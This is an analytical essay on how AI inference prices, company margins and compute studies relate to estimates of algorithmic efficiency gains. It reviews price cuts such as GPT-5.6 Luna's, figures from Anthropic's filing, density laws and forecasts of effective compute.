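Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose by 3× to 18× a year, depending on the benchmark, while the price of a fixed score fell. Both can happen because the best model's score keeps improving. Suppose the best model scores 60% on a test this year and costs $10 to run. Next year a small model reaches 60% for $2, a 5× fall in the price of that score. The new best model scores 80% but costs $50 to run, 5× as much as the previous best.

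The range of 3× to 18× is a rough estimate, because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. But the larger samples show that higher spending explains part of the progress in scores. Among frontier models, GPQA-Diamond scores improved about half as fast once the researchers adjusted for price. The adjustment made less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, where more than 80% of the improvement remained.

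The rising cost of running the best models also makes AI development more expensive. Many companies improve their models by having them produce large numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, so the cost of training rises with the cost of each answer. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that access to the best models could become limited to people and organisations with large budgets.

The 3× gain therefore applies only to work of a fixed quality. If a research lab keeps using models of the same ability, the gain lets it do three times as much work on the same chips. But if it switches to the best model every year and the cost per task rises 3×, the same budget pays for only a third as many tasks.

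## Margins, losses and price cuts

The residual gives the wrong figure for algorithmic efficiency when markups change. An analyst who knows the markup at the start and end of a period can correct it:

*efficiency gain = measured residual × (markup at the end ÷ markup at the start)*

Companies usually report gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. A company with a 50% gross margin spends 50 cents on those costs for each dollar of revenue, so its markup is 2. In general, the markup is 1 ÷ (1 − gross margin).

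### Why markups change

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge an early premium for a new level of performance. When competition removes that premium, the residual comes out too large, especially in short series. A 3× premium that disappears within a year multiplies the annual residual by 3 in a one-year series, but by only about 1.7 in a two-year series and 1.2 in a five-year one.

Companies can also use investors' money to sell below cost. A constant subsidy, like any constant markup, has no effect on the residual. But if a company that used to sell at cost starts charging half its costs, the residual is twice the real gain. When it later raises its prices back to cost, the residual for that period is half the real gain.

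Margins can also rise while prices fall, which makes the residual too small. In May 2026, *Anthropic in talks for $30–50B round at $950B valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic's gross margin had risen from 38% to 70%. The cost of earning a dollar would then have dropped from 62 cents to 30 cents, so unit costs would have fallen by a factor of about 2.1 on top of any price cut. If prices had halved over the same period, unit costs would have fallen by a factor of about 4.1.

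### OpenAI's 80% price cut

Price cuts on an existing model are a useful test because a better model can't be the cause. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (30 July 2026), OpenAI announced an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of its three GPT-5.6 models, and a 20% cut for the mid-range Terra. The price of the top model, Sol, did not change. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists only one version of the model, so customers were apparently getting the same Luna for a fifth of the price.

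OpenAI said it was passing on savings from making its models cheaper to run. Its engineers had given figures for two of the improvements the day before, in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). Rewriting the low-level programs that run on the chips, together with related work, cut serving costs by 20%. Better speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the main model to check at once, improved the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

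If both savings apply in full, they lower costs by a factor of about 1.25 × 1.15 = 1.44. The table shows how this would affect each model's markup, using the old and new prices from *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

| Model | Old price per million tokens (input / output) | New price | Price fall | Markup if costs fell 1.44× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
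| Sol | $5 / $30 | $5 / $30 | none | rises 1.44× |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | 1.25× | rises 1.15× |
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | 5× | falls 3.5× |

The two savings therefore leave a factor of 3.5 in Luna's price unexplained. OpenAI also credits settings tuned to each kind of workload and better distribution of work between chips, which it says reduced costs dramatically, but it gives no figures for either. These could account for some of the 3.5×, but OpenAI doesn't say that any of them helped Luna more than the other models, and its 20% figure seems to refer to Sol, whose price didn't change.

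The launch prices also look more chosen than calculated from costs. Terra cost exactly half as much as Sol, and Luna exactly a fifth. After the cut, Luna cost 4% as much as Sol. According to OpenAI's developer page, Luna roughly corresponds to the "nano" tier of earlier GPT-5 models, yet a user in the forum thread remarked that it became cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a model from the tier above, only after the cut.

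The timing also suggests that the launch price included a premium. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), the cut came three weeks after launch, when OpenAI was under pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI describes the savings as the result of years of work, so it must already have had many of them when it set the launch price. Much of the fivefold cut therefore probably came from reducing the markup, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much without knowing Luna's actual costs.

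In September, OpenAI replaced Luna with GPT-6 Luna, priced at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. The company attributed the cut to better inference and caching (reusing earlier calculations), according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). This second cut doesn't isolate the markup as the first did, because the model also changed. By late October, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had the same two prices, according to *How much does it cost to run AI features* (eChai Ventures, 2026). Two companies with different models and different chips are unlikely to have identical costs, so at least one of them probably set its price with the other's in mind.

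### The price behind the 725-fold example

Luna is also the final model in Roodman and Bye's best-known example, in which the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold. They don't say whether they used Luna's price before or after the cut, but the cost of $0.0004 per question suggests the later price. Ignoring the cost of reading the question, $0.0004 buys at most 67 output tokens at the launch price, or about 50 words, which is very little for solving a difficult science problem. At the new price, it buys up to 333 tokens.

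The dates also fit. Roodman and Bye start on 31 January 2025 and describe the interval as just under 18 months. The price cut came one day short of 18 months after that date.

At Luna's launch price, the same answers would have cost five times as much, and the fall would have been about 145-fold, or roughly 30-fold a year instead of 80-fold. The price cut accounts for 24% of the whole fall on a logarithmic scale, and it happened overnight without any change to the model.

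OpenAI's own comparison is similarly sensitive to the price cut. OpenAI says Luna matches models that were among the best a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, a fall of almost 17×. If that figure uses the new price, as seems likely, the same comparison the day before the cut would have given 30%, a fall of 3.3×.

A single example matters much less in an average over five benchmarks and several years. But analysts could easily check how much price cuts on existing models contribute to that average by recalculating the trend with every model held at its launch price. That trend would still include changes in markup from one model to the next.

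### Margins at OpenAI and Anthropic

Company accounts give a broader view of markups. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned share sale, contains some of the most detailed figures so far. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the filing that Anthropic spent $1.02 billion serving customers in the first half of 2025, against revenue of $1.16 billion. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion against revenue of $16.29 billion. Its gross margin rose from 12% to 85%, well above the 70% reported in May.

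Figures for earlier years come from leaks. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) gives Anthropic's 2024 gross margin as −94%, or −109% with free users included. Muppidi (2026) reported in The Information that Anthropic expected a 40% margin for 2025, while OpenAI's margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

The table's last column shows how much more costs fell than prices. To correct a residual for the same company and period, an analyst would multiply it by this number.

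| Company and period | Gross margin | Cost per dollar of revenue | Fall in cost ÷ fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2025 | 40% to 33% | $0.60 to $0.67 | 0.9 |
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 (company forecast) | −94% to 40% | $1.94 to $0.60 | 3.2 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 12% to 85% | $0.88 to $0.15 | 6.0 |
| The same, after partner fees and marketing | 2% to 66% | $0.98 to $0.34 | 2.9 |

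OpenAI's margin changed little, so the correction is small. If its prices fell 10× in a year, its costs fell about 9×. Anthropic's costs fell much faster than its prices, so its correction is large and in the opposite direction.

Part of Anthropic's sixfold gain comes from keeping its chips busy, which lowers the cost per answer, rather than from better algorithms. The company buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and says its customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. Anthropic also trains models, does research and serves customers on the same pool of computers, and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost among them. Moving some of the cost from serving to research would raise the gross margin without saving any money.

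Counting all of Anthropic's computing costs, including training, avoids that problem. These costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, a drop of about 3.7×, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But this ratio doesn't measure serving efficiency either, because it can fall just because sales grow faster than the research budget.

Multiplying the 8.7× residual from Epoch AI's prices by 6 would also be a mistake. Anthropic's accounts average over everything it sells, including its most expensive models, while the lowest price for a given score usually comes from a cheap model such as Luna. A company can earn a high margin on its best model and almost nothing on its cheapest.

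Anthropic's more recent price cuts seem to follow its costs more closely. The company says Opus 5.5, released in September, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, because of a lower price and greater efficiency, and that it preserved its margins. If margins were preserved, the residual for that step needs no correction.

### Are falling prices just a subsidy?

AI companies lose a lot of money, so falling prices could mean that investors are covering a growing share of the costs. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr suggested adding the companies' operating losses to their prices, and expected the decline to look much less steep as a result.

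Anthropic's price decline is steeper after adjusting for its losses. The company had an operating loss of $2.14 billion in the first half of 2025, when it spent $2.84 for each dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, it lost $693 million and spent $1.04 per dollar of revenue. If its prices had covered its spending in both periods, they would have fallen a further 2.7×. Subsidies can't explain the price decline, because they shrank rapidly over the same period.

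OpenAI's losses are much larger. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites audited accounts for 2025 that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. They show $13.07 billion of revenue, $34 billion of costs and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. If the 33% gross margin applies to the same revenue, serving customers cost about $8.8 billion, roughly a quarter of the total. The rest went on things like training, research, staff and marketing. On average, then, OpenAI sold its services for more than they cost to run, although some products may have lost money.

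The distinction matters because the residual is about the compute needed to produce an answer, and training costs don't change when a customer asks one more question. Over the long run, prices also have to cover training, because AI companies have to train new models constantly. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* points out that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Counting an arbitrary share of research and development (say, half) as a cost of sales would lower the gross margin for the first half of the year from 85% to about 55%.

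Losses can also grow because hardware gets more expensive. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. It returned to a loss in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) puts the loss at $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity rented on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year agreements. An analyst who assumed that Anthropic's hardware was getting 33% cheaper a year, in line with chip prices, would underestimate its efficiency gains for that quarter.

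Some companies that build products on other companies' models are more clearly selling below cost. The Information reported that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had a gross margin of −23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, meaning that it spent $1.23 on providing its product for each dollar of revenue. The Information also found that some start-ups record part of their AI costs as marketing, which makes their gross margins look better. Selling below cost lowers what users of these products pay, but it doesn't affect studies based on the token prices that model providers charge.

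### Trading speed for price

A company can lower its price without changing its markup by giving each customer slower service. In Erdil's model of inference costs, serving more users at once spreads the cost of reading the model's parameters across them. But the chip also has to read a record of each user's conversation, so each additional user slightly lengthens the step in which every user gets one new token.

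Suppose a chip that rents for $2 an hour takes 10 milliseconds to read a model's parameters, and each user's conversation adds 0.1 milliseconds.

| Users served at once | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 ms | 99 | 99 | $5.61 |
| 50 | 15 ms | 67 | 3,333 | $0.17 |
| 200 | 30 ms | 33 | 6,667 | $0.08 |

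Going from 1 user to 50 makes tokens over 30 times cheaper and slows each user down by only a third. Going from 50 to 200 halves both the cost and the speed. The model, the chip and the number of calculations per token are the same in every row, so the saving doesn't come from a better algorithm, but an analyst who looked only at prices would attribute it to one.

Erdil's full model also includes limits on how fast chips process and exchange data, and calculates the fastest service possible at each cost per token. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes the same trade-off between speed and cost in a test of real systems, where each chip produces the most output when serving many users at once.

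AI companies sell different points along this curve. OpenAI's Fast mode runs Sol up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard service for twice the price. eChai Ventures reports discounts of about half for work that can wait. If both options are available for the same model, its most expensive tokens cost about four times as much as its cheapest.

Slower service can't explain every price fall. OpenAI says Luna is much cheaper than the year-old models it matches and nearly nine times as fast. At equal speed, its cost advantage would probably be larger. Studies that ignore speed can therefore overstate or understate the fall in cost, and the best remedy is to compare prices at a fixed minimum speed.

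### How well open-weight hosts control for markups

Restricting the data to open-weight models, as Gundlach and colleagues did, removes some of these problems because rival hosts can undercut one another. *How Fast Is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference*, the first version of their study, suggests that cheap open-weight models also pulled down the prices of closed ones around May 2024.

Competition doesn't guarantee thin margins, however. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* assumes that prices in a competitive market approach the cost of serving one more customer, but it also cites DeepSeek figures that don't fit this assumption. DeepSeek was among the cheapest hosts of its own open-weight models, yet it reported a theoretical profit of 545% over cost. That puts revenue at 6.45 times cost, for a gross margin of about 84%, close to Anthropic's. The real margin was lower, because the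 calculation ignores discounts and applies the price of DeepSeek's more expensive model to all use.

One possible explanation is that DeepSeek could run its models far more cheaply than other hosts and only had to match their prices. In Erdil's comparison, by contrast, hosts' prices for two Llama 3 models were less than twice the cost of renting the chips. If the lowest price in a series came first from a host with a markup of 6.45 and later from one with a markup of 2, the fall in markup alone would look like a 3.2× gain in efficiency.

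Temporary offers cause a related problem, because Gundlach and colleagues left out price increases. Suppose a host charges 50 cents instead of $1 for a month to attract customers. Their data would include the cut but not the return to $1, so the price would appear to have halved for good.

The lowest price can also come from an unusually slow host. If such hosts become more common, open-weight prices fall even though the models are no more efficient. The control therefore removes the early premiums on closed models better than it removes differences between hosts. An analyst could improve it by following the same hosts over time, excluding temporary offers and requiring a minimum speed.

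## Measuring algorithmic efficiency without prices

Several research groups have measured algorithmic efficiency by counting the compute, parameters or energy that models need. Markups, rents and discounts don't distort these counts, so they can be used to check the price residuals of about 3× and 8.7× a year. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from less than 2× to about 60×, partly because some groups study the resources needed to run a finished model and others study those needed to train one.

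### Correct answers per watt

In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues studied models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. They divided a model's average accuracy on chat and reasoning questions by the average power its chip drew while answering. The ratio for each year's best small model, run on that year's best local chip, rose 5.3× between 2023 and 2025. They attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and a factor of 1.7 to better hardware.

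The 3.1× is a total for the two years, or about 1.8× a year. (One figure in the paper gives the period as 16 months, which would make it 2.3× a year, but the yearly results run from 2023 to 2025.)

The models' contribution appears to consist entirely of better answers, not reduced compute. The share of questions that the best small model answered successfully rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025, and that 3.1-fold rise accounts for the whole contribution. A new model that matched the old success rate with a tenth of the compute would not have increased the contribution. Because no model can answer more than 100% of the questions, this part of the measure can rise only another 1.4× from its 2025 level, however little compute a given score comes to require.

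### Smaller models with the same scores

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring the algorithmic efficiency behind the price residual by estimating how large a model has to be to reach a given score. A version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025.

They began by training small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on different amounts of text. They then fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training:

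*error = a × N^−α + b × D^−β*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. A second curve converts the error into a benchmark score. Working backwards through both steps gives the size at which a reference model would match any real model, and from that its density:

*density = parameters the reference model would need ÷ parameters the real model has*

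A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2.

Across 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly 12× a year. MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral about four months after Mistral's release. For models that use all their parameters for every token, compute per token falls in proportion to size.

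The 12× figure is higher than either price residual, but part of it comes from training on more text. The method always calculates the reference size assuming 1 trillion training tokens, while a real model may have been trained on many more, and it counts the benefit of that extra text as density. The trend also follows only the densest models. For large models, the comparison extrapolates a long way from reference models with fewer than a billion parameters.

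Knowledge of facts doesn't follow the same trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports tests of factual recall on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If density had doubled every 3.5 months for facts too, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The actual trend was under 2 points a year and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A cheap new model that equals an older, larger one in mathematics may therefore recall far fewer facts, and a residual based on reasoning tests would overstate the saving for work that depends on recall.

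### New software on the same chip

Tests on a single chip can isolate the effect of serving software. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-centre system got 11 to 20 times as much accuracy from each joule of energy when it served 64 requests at once instead of one. Lowering the precision of a model's numbers towards 4 bits cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5 per step. But these settings were all available at the same time, so the tests don't give a yearly rate of progress.

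Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives some examples from training. FlashAttention, which reorganises how a chip reads and writes its memory, tripled the speed of certain training runs. In a public speed contest for training a small model, a newer version of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, alone produced a 9% gain in 2024. Byrnes, who claims no expertise in training language models, guesses that such work could make a hasty first setup about 20 times as efficient, and a setup that engineers have already worked on for months perhaps 3 times as efficient.

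These gains have a limit. Suppose better software raises the useful output of a chip from 20% to 60% of its theoretical peak over two years. Costs fall 1.7× a year during that time, but can then fall by at most another 1.7× in total. A forecaster who extended the early trend for five years would predict output above the chip's theoretical peak.

### Training compute from 2012 to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for training. It uses over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predict standard collections of text, and fits equations that separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. The training compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year.

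Over the whole period, that trend adds up to a gain of about 22,000×. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for this gain by testing individual techniques. They trained small models with and without each one and measured how much more compute the models needed without it. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7×, but the techniques combined gave only 7.9×.

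Much of the remainder seems to come from a single change of design. Until about 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which process text one token after another. Almost all current ones are Transformers, which process many tokens in parallel. In the experiments, Transformers needed about 8 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. The advantage grew with the size of the training run because the Transformer's error fell faster as compute increased. If the error falls in proportion to compute^−p for the old design and compute^−q for the new one, then

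*saving ∝ compute^(1 − p/q)*

With invented values of 0.06 for *p* and 0.08 for *q*, a training run with 10,000 times as much compute would have a saving 10 times as large.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues extended their measured curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute that the trend among notable models implies for 2023. At that scale, the switch to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training text, which developers adopted from 2022, cut it by a further 3.7×, and everything else they included cut it by 2.6×. The total is about 3,360× over 11 years, or 2.1× a year. The first two savings depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Only the 2.6×, which amounts to about 9% a year, would have helped developers of any size.

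The historical 3× a year can therefore include gains from building larger models, not just from new inventions. Byrnes points out that if every developer had adopted Transformers in 2018 and then only built larger ones, the method that Ho and colleagues used would still have found rapid algorithmic progress, because each larger model would have gained more from the same invention. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that one sequence of growing Transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but makes no progress relative to a simpler Transformer.

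The exact multipliers are uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 training runs were much larger. The researchers could also have missed better settings for LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up. Training data, which they didn't run experiments on, may explain part of the 6.5× gap between their total and 22,000×.

One small case suggests that data matters a great deal. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could use a program called nanochat to train a model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The 600-fold fall comes from real training bills, but how it divides is a guess. Byrnes's rough split is 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from software tuned to the chips and 8× from better data. The last three multiply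 to 100×, or 1.9× a year.

### Newer models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, bring the training evidence up to March 2025. They compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, the general-knowledge test, using an equation that separates four influences:

*logit(score) = b × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder*

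A tenfold increase in compute raises the left side by 0.79, and moving from the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) to the last (July 2024 to March 2025) raises it by 0.69. The change of period therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79), or about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so this shared progress is equivalent to roughly 3.5× more compute each year.

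The detailed results fit a steady 3× less well than that suggests. The equation gives a gain of 7.8× by the middle period and 7.5× by the last, so all the progress came by the middle period. Among the major developers alone, the estimated gain over the whole period was only 2.2×, and there may have been none.

The range between developers was much wider. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's Phi 4 also set the final price in three of Epoch AI's 2025 price series. A few companies that are unusually good at making small models may therefore account for much of the fall in prices.

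Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest amount of training compute with which a model reached a modest score of 15%, corrected for guessing. From January 2023 to March 2025, that minimum fell 50-fold among the major developers, or about 6× a year, and about 8,000-fold with small developers included, or about 60× a year. By contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute, and the training compute of those models grew about 5,000-fold. Some of the compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, but the result also held without them.

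The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI risk, published a similarly high estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls 16× or 60× a year, depending on how the trends are averaged. The author's overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. A LessWrong reader objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and to have learned to reason at length. The author accepted the concern about benchmarks but was inclined to count reasoning as algorithmic progress. Reasoning does save training compute, but a model that writes a long chain of reasoning also costs more to run.

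### What could produce the price residual

Five kinds of improvement can make answers cheaper, and they have different effects on the total amount of compute.

| Technique | Cost of running | Cost of training | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training text | Falls | Rises | Moves cost to training, and saves compute only if enough people use the model |
| Distillation | Falls | Rises if the large model's work counts | Moves cost to training, unless the large model already exists |
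| Mixture of experts | Falls | Falls | Saves compute at both stages |
| Lower-precision weights | Falls | Changes little | Makes each operation cheaper without reducing their number |
| Better serving software | Falls | Doesn't change | Gets more work out of each hour of chip time |

The error equation from Xiao and colleagues shows how developers can use more training text to make up for a smaller model. In a simple invented version, *error = 1/√N + 1/√D*, where N is the model's size and D is the amount of training text, a model of size 4 trained on 4 units of text has an error of 1. The table shows other models with the same error.

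| Model size | Training text | Training compute | Compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1× | 100% |
| 2 | 11.7 | 1.5× | 50% |
| 1.5 | 29.7 | 2.8× | 38% |
| 1.1 | 462 | 32× | 28% |

Halving the model saves compute overall once users have generated about 2.7 times as many tokens as the original training text contained, assuming 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token and 2 FLOP per parameter for each token served. Further cuts quickly require much more training compute, and a model of size 1 would need infinite text. A developer can therefore lower prices this way only for a while.

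Using more training compute to reduce the compute needed per answer could explain a large part of the price residual. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut the compute per answer about tenfold. If the developers of small models increased their training compute by 5× a year and used the whole increase for this purpose, answers would need 2.2× to 5× less compute each year. That range includes the 3.2× residual for open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond. The real contribution is probably smaller, because developers also use extra compute to make better models.

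Distillation, in which a small model trains on a large one's answers, has a similar effect. Byrnes proposes this as the main reason the price of reaching a fixed score keeps falling, because small models improve as the largest models they learn from improve.

The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Xiao and colleagues found that distillation and pruning (removing parts of a finished model) usually produced models with a lower density than the original. The explanation can still be right, because a less dense model can cost less to run. If a company halves a model's size and its effective size falls to 40% of the original's, its density drops by a fifth, but it costs half as much to run. When the original is much better than last year's models, even a less dense copy may beat them at low cost.

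The compute behind distillation is easy to miss. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters generates 1 trillion tokens to train a student with 10 billion parameters. Generating the text takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, while training the student takes only 6 × 10²² FLOP, so counting only the student's training leaves out 94% of this compute. It also leaves out the compute used to train the large model.

The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found may have this problem. It ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by pruning a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it with distillation. The study's compute figure for Minitron, 10^21.4 FLOP, is only enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, so it appears to leave out the training of the larger model.

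A mixture-of-experts model saves compute more directly, because it sends each token through only some of its parameters. Mixtral-8x7B has 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion per token, so it needs around a quarter of the calculation of an ordinary model that size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that the design needs about half the training compute to reach a given performance. The chip still has to store all 47 billion parameters. Developers also gain from switching to this design only once.

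Lower precision reduces the memory a model needs. Mixtral takes up 94 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but about 24 at 4 bits, which fits on a single workstation card. The model still performs just as many operations, so a study that counts operations finds no improvement, even though the price may fall severalfold.

Most serving software lowers running costs while leaving the amount of calculation nearly unchanged. Grouping users' requests or arranging memory better, for example, keeps the chip busier. Speculative decoding even adds some calculation, because the main model rejects part of the draft that a smaller model writes. The studies of training compute leave out all of these savings.

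Reasoning models shift compute in the opposite direction, from training to running. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute. That is a large gain on problems that earlier models could solve only with far more training, but on easy problems the extra tokens may only add to the compute used per answer.

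### Why several estimates are close to 3×

The table converts the main results to annual factors.

| What the study measures | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Training compute, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| The same, without gains that depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 1.1× |
| Training compute, shared progress, Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | about 3.5× |
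| Training compute to match an existing capability, MIRI | Recent models | 16× to 60× |
| Parameters for a given score, Xiao and colleagues | 2023–2024 | 12× |
| Success rate of the best small model, Saad-Falcon and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 1.8× |
| Price residual for open-weight models, Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | about 3× |

Tadepalli notes that the last figure is close to the one from Ho and colleagues, and concludes that the measurements for training and running models agree. But the two figures describe different processes in different years. The gain in training from 2012 to 2023 came largely from Transformers becoming more useful as training runs grew. The fall in prices during 2024 and 2025 probably owes more to heavily trained small models, distillation and better serving.

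Better methods, such as mixture-of-experts designs, can make both training and running a model more efficient, but the two rates of improvement needn't match. Extra training text reduces the compute needed to run a model and increases the compute needed to train it, while long reasoning does the reverse. The available estimates also range from 1.1× to 60×, so it isn't surprising that a few fall near 3×. Byrnes, who compares three such estimates, likewise thinks their similar values have different explanations. The match is probably a coincidence and shouldn't increase confidence in either number.

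### Effective compute in forecasts

Forecasters often combine hardware and algorithms in a quantity called effective compute, the amount of compute it would have taken to get the same result with older methods. If a training run uses 5 times as much compute as last year's and the methods are 3 times as efficient, effective compute has grown by a factor of 15.

That calculation should include only training efficiency. Epoch AI reports that training compute grows 5× a year. Multiplying that by the 8.7× price residual gives 43.5×, but this wrongly counts cheaper answers as gains in training efficiency.

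The error compounds quickly. After three years, the first calculation gives an increase of about 3,400× and the second about 82,000×, which is 24 times as large. If a future ability needed 1,000 times today's effective compute, the first calculation would put it 2.6 years away and the second 1.8 years.

The product also assumes that algorithms would improve at the same rate however fast compute grew. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculated a 63% yearly gain over LSTMs with compute growing about 4.1× a year. By the same relationship, the gain would be about 75% a year if compute grew 5× a year, but only 27% if it grew 2×.

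Gains from engineering work can also be counted twice. In an example from Byrnes, a company trains at 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because a larger number of chips is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60%. This makes the new system 1.5× more efficient, but a forecast that already counts all the new chips at 60% shouldn't add that gain again.

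*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates algorithmic progress in training by subtraction. According to Tadepalli, its central estimate is 3.6× a year (1.27 in natural logarithms), while training compute grows 4.5× a year. Effective compute, the product of the two, grows about 16× a year. The forecast links this growth to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time.

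Replacing the 3.6× with the price residual of 8.7× would noticeably change that forecast. With 3.6×, algorithms account for 46% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. METR found that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the time horizon would double every 285 days. With 8.7×, the algorithmic share would be 59% and the doubling time 222 days. The forecaster would then expect progress to slow less if compute stopped growing, although some of the difference between 3.6× and 8.7× may have come from spending more on training.

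Price residuals are better suited to forecasting how much work AI systems can do at a fixed level of quality. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the yearly growth of computing capacity at 2.6×. If companies used a constant share of that capacity to run models, a residual of 3.2× would let them do 8.3 times as much work of the same quality, and a residual of 8.7× would let them do about 23 times as much. Epoch's separate figure for growth in the capacity to run AI agents, 4.6×, already includes some of the speed gains in the residual, so multiplying it by the residual would count those gains twice.

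Tadepalli needs an estimate of how efficiently AI models run, because the less compute each AI researcher takes to run, the more of them a fixed stock of chips can support. But half the weight in the efficiency estimate goes to studies that measure training efficiency instead. The combined estimate is that efficiency grows 2.5× a year, or 0.92 in natural logarithms.

The fixed stock of chips also creates a problem for the efficiency estimate. Tadepalli excludes past progress that came from growth in training compute when estimating how fast AI can take over new tasks, but not when estimating efficiency. Dividing out hardware prices doesn't remove the savings that companies bought with larger training runs. If those savings made up half of the 3.2× on a logarithmic scale, better methods would account for about 1.8×, and the ratio that has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating would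 fall from 1.07 to 0.73.
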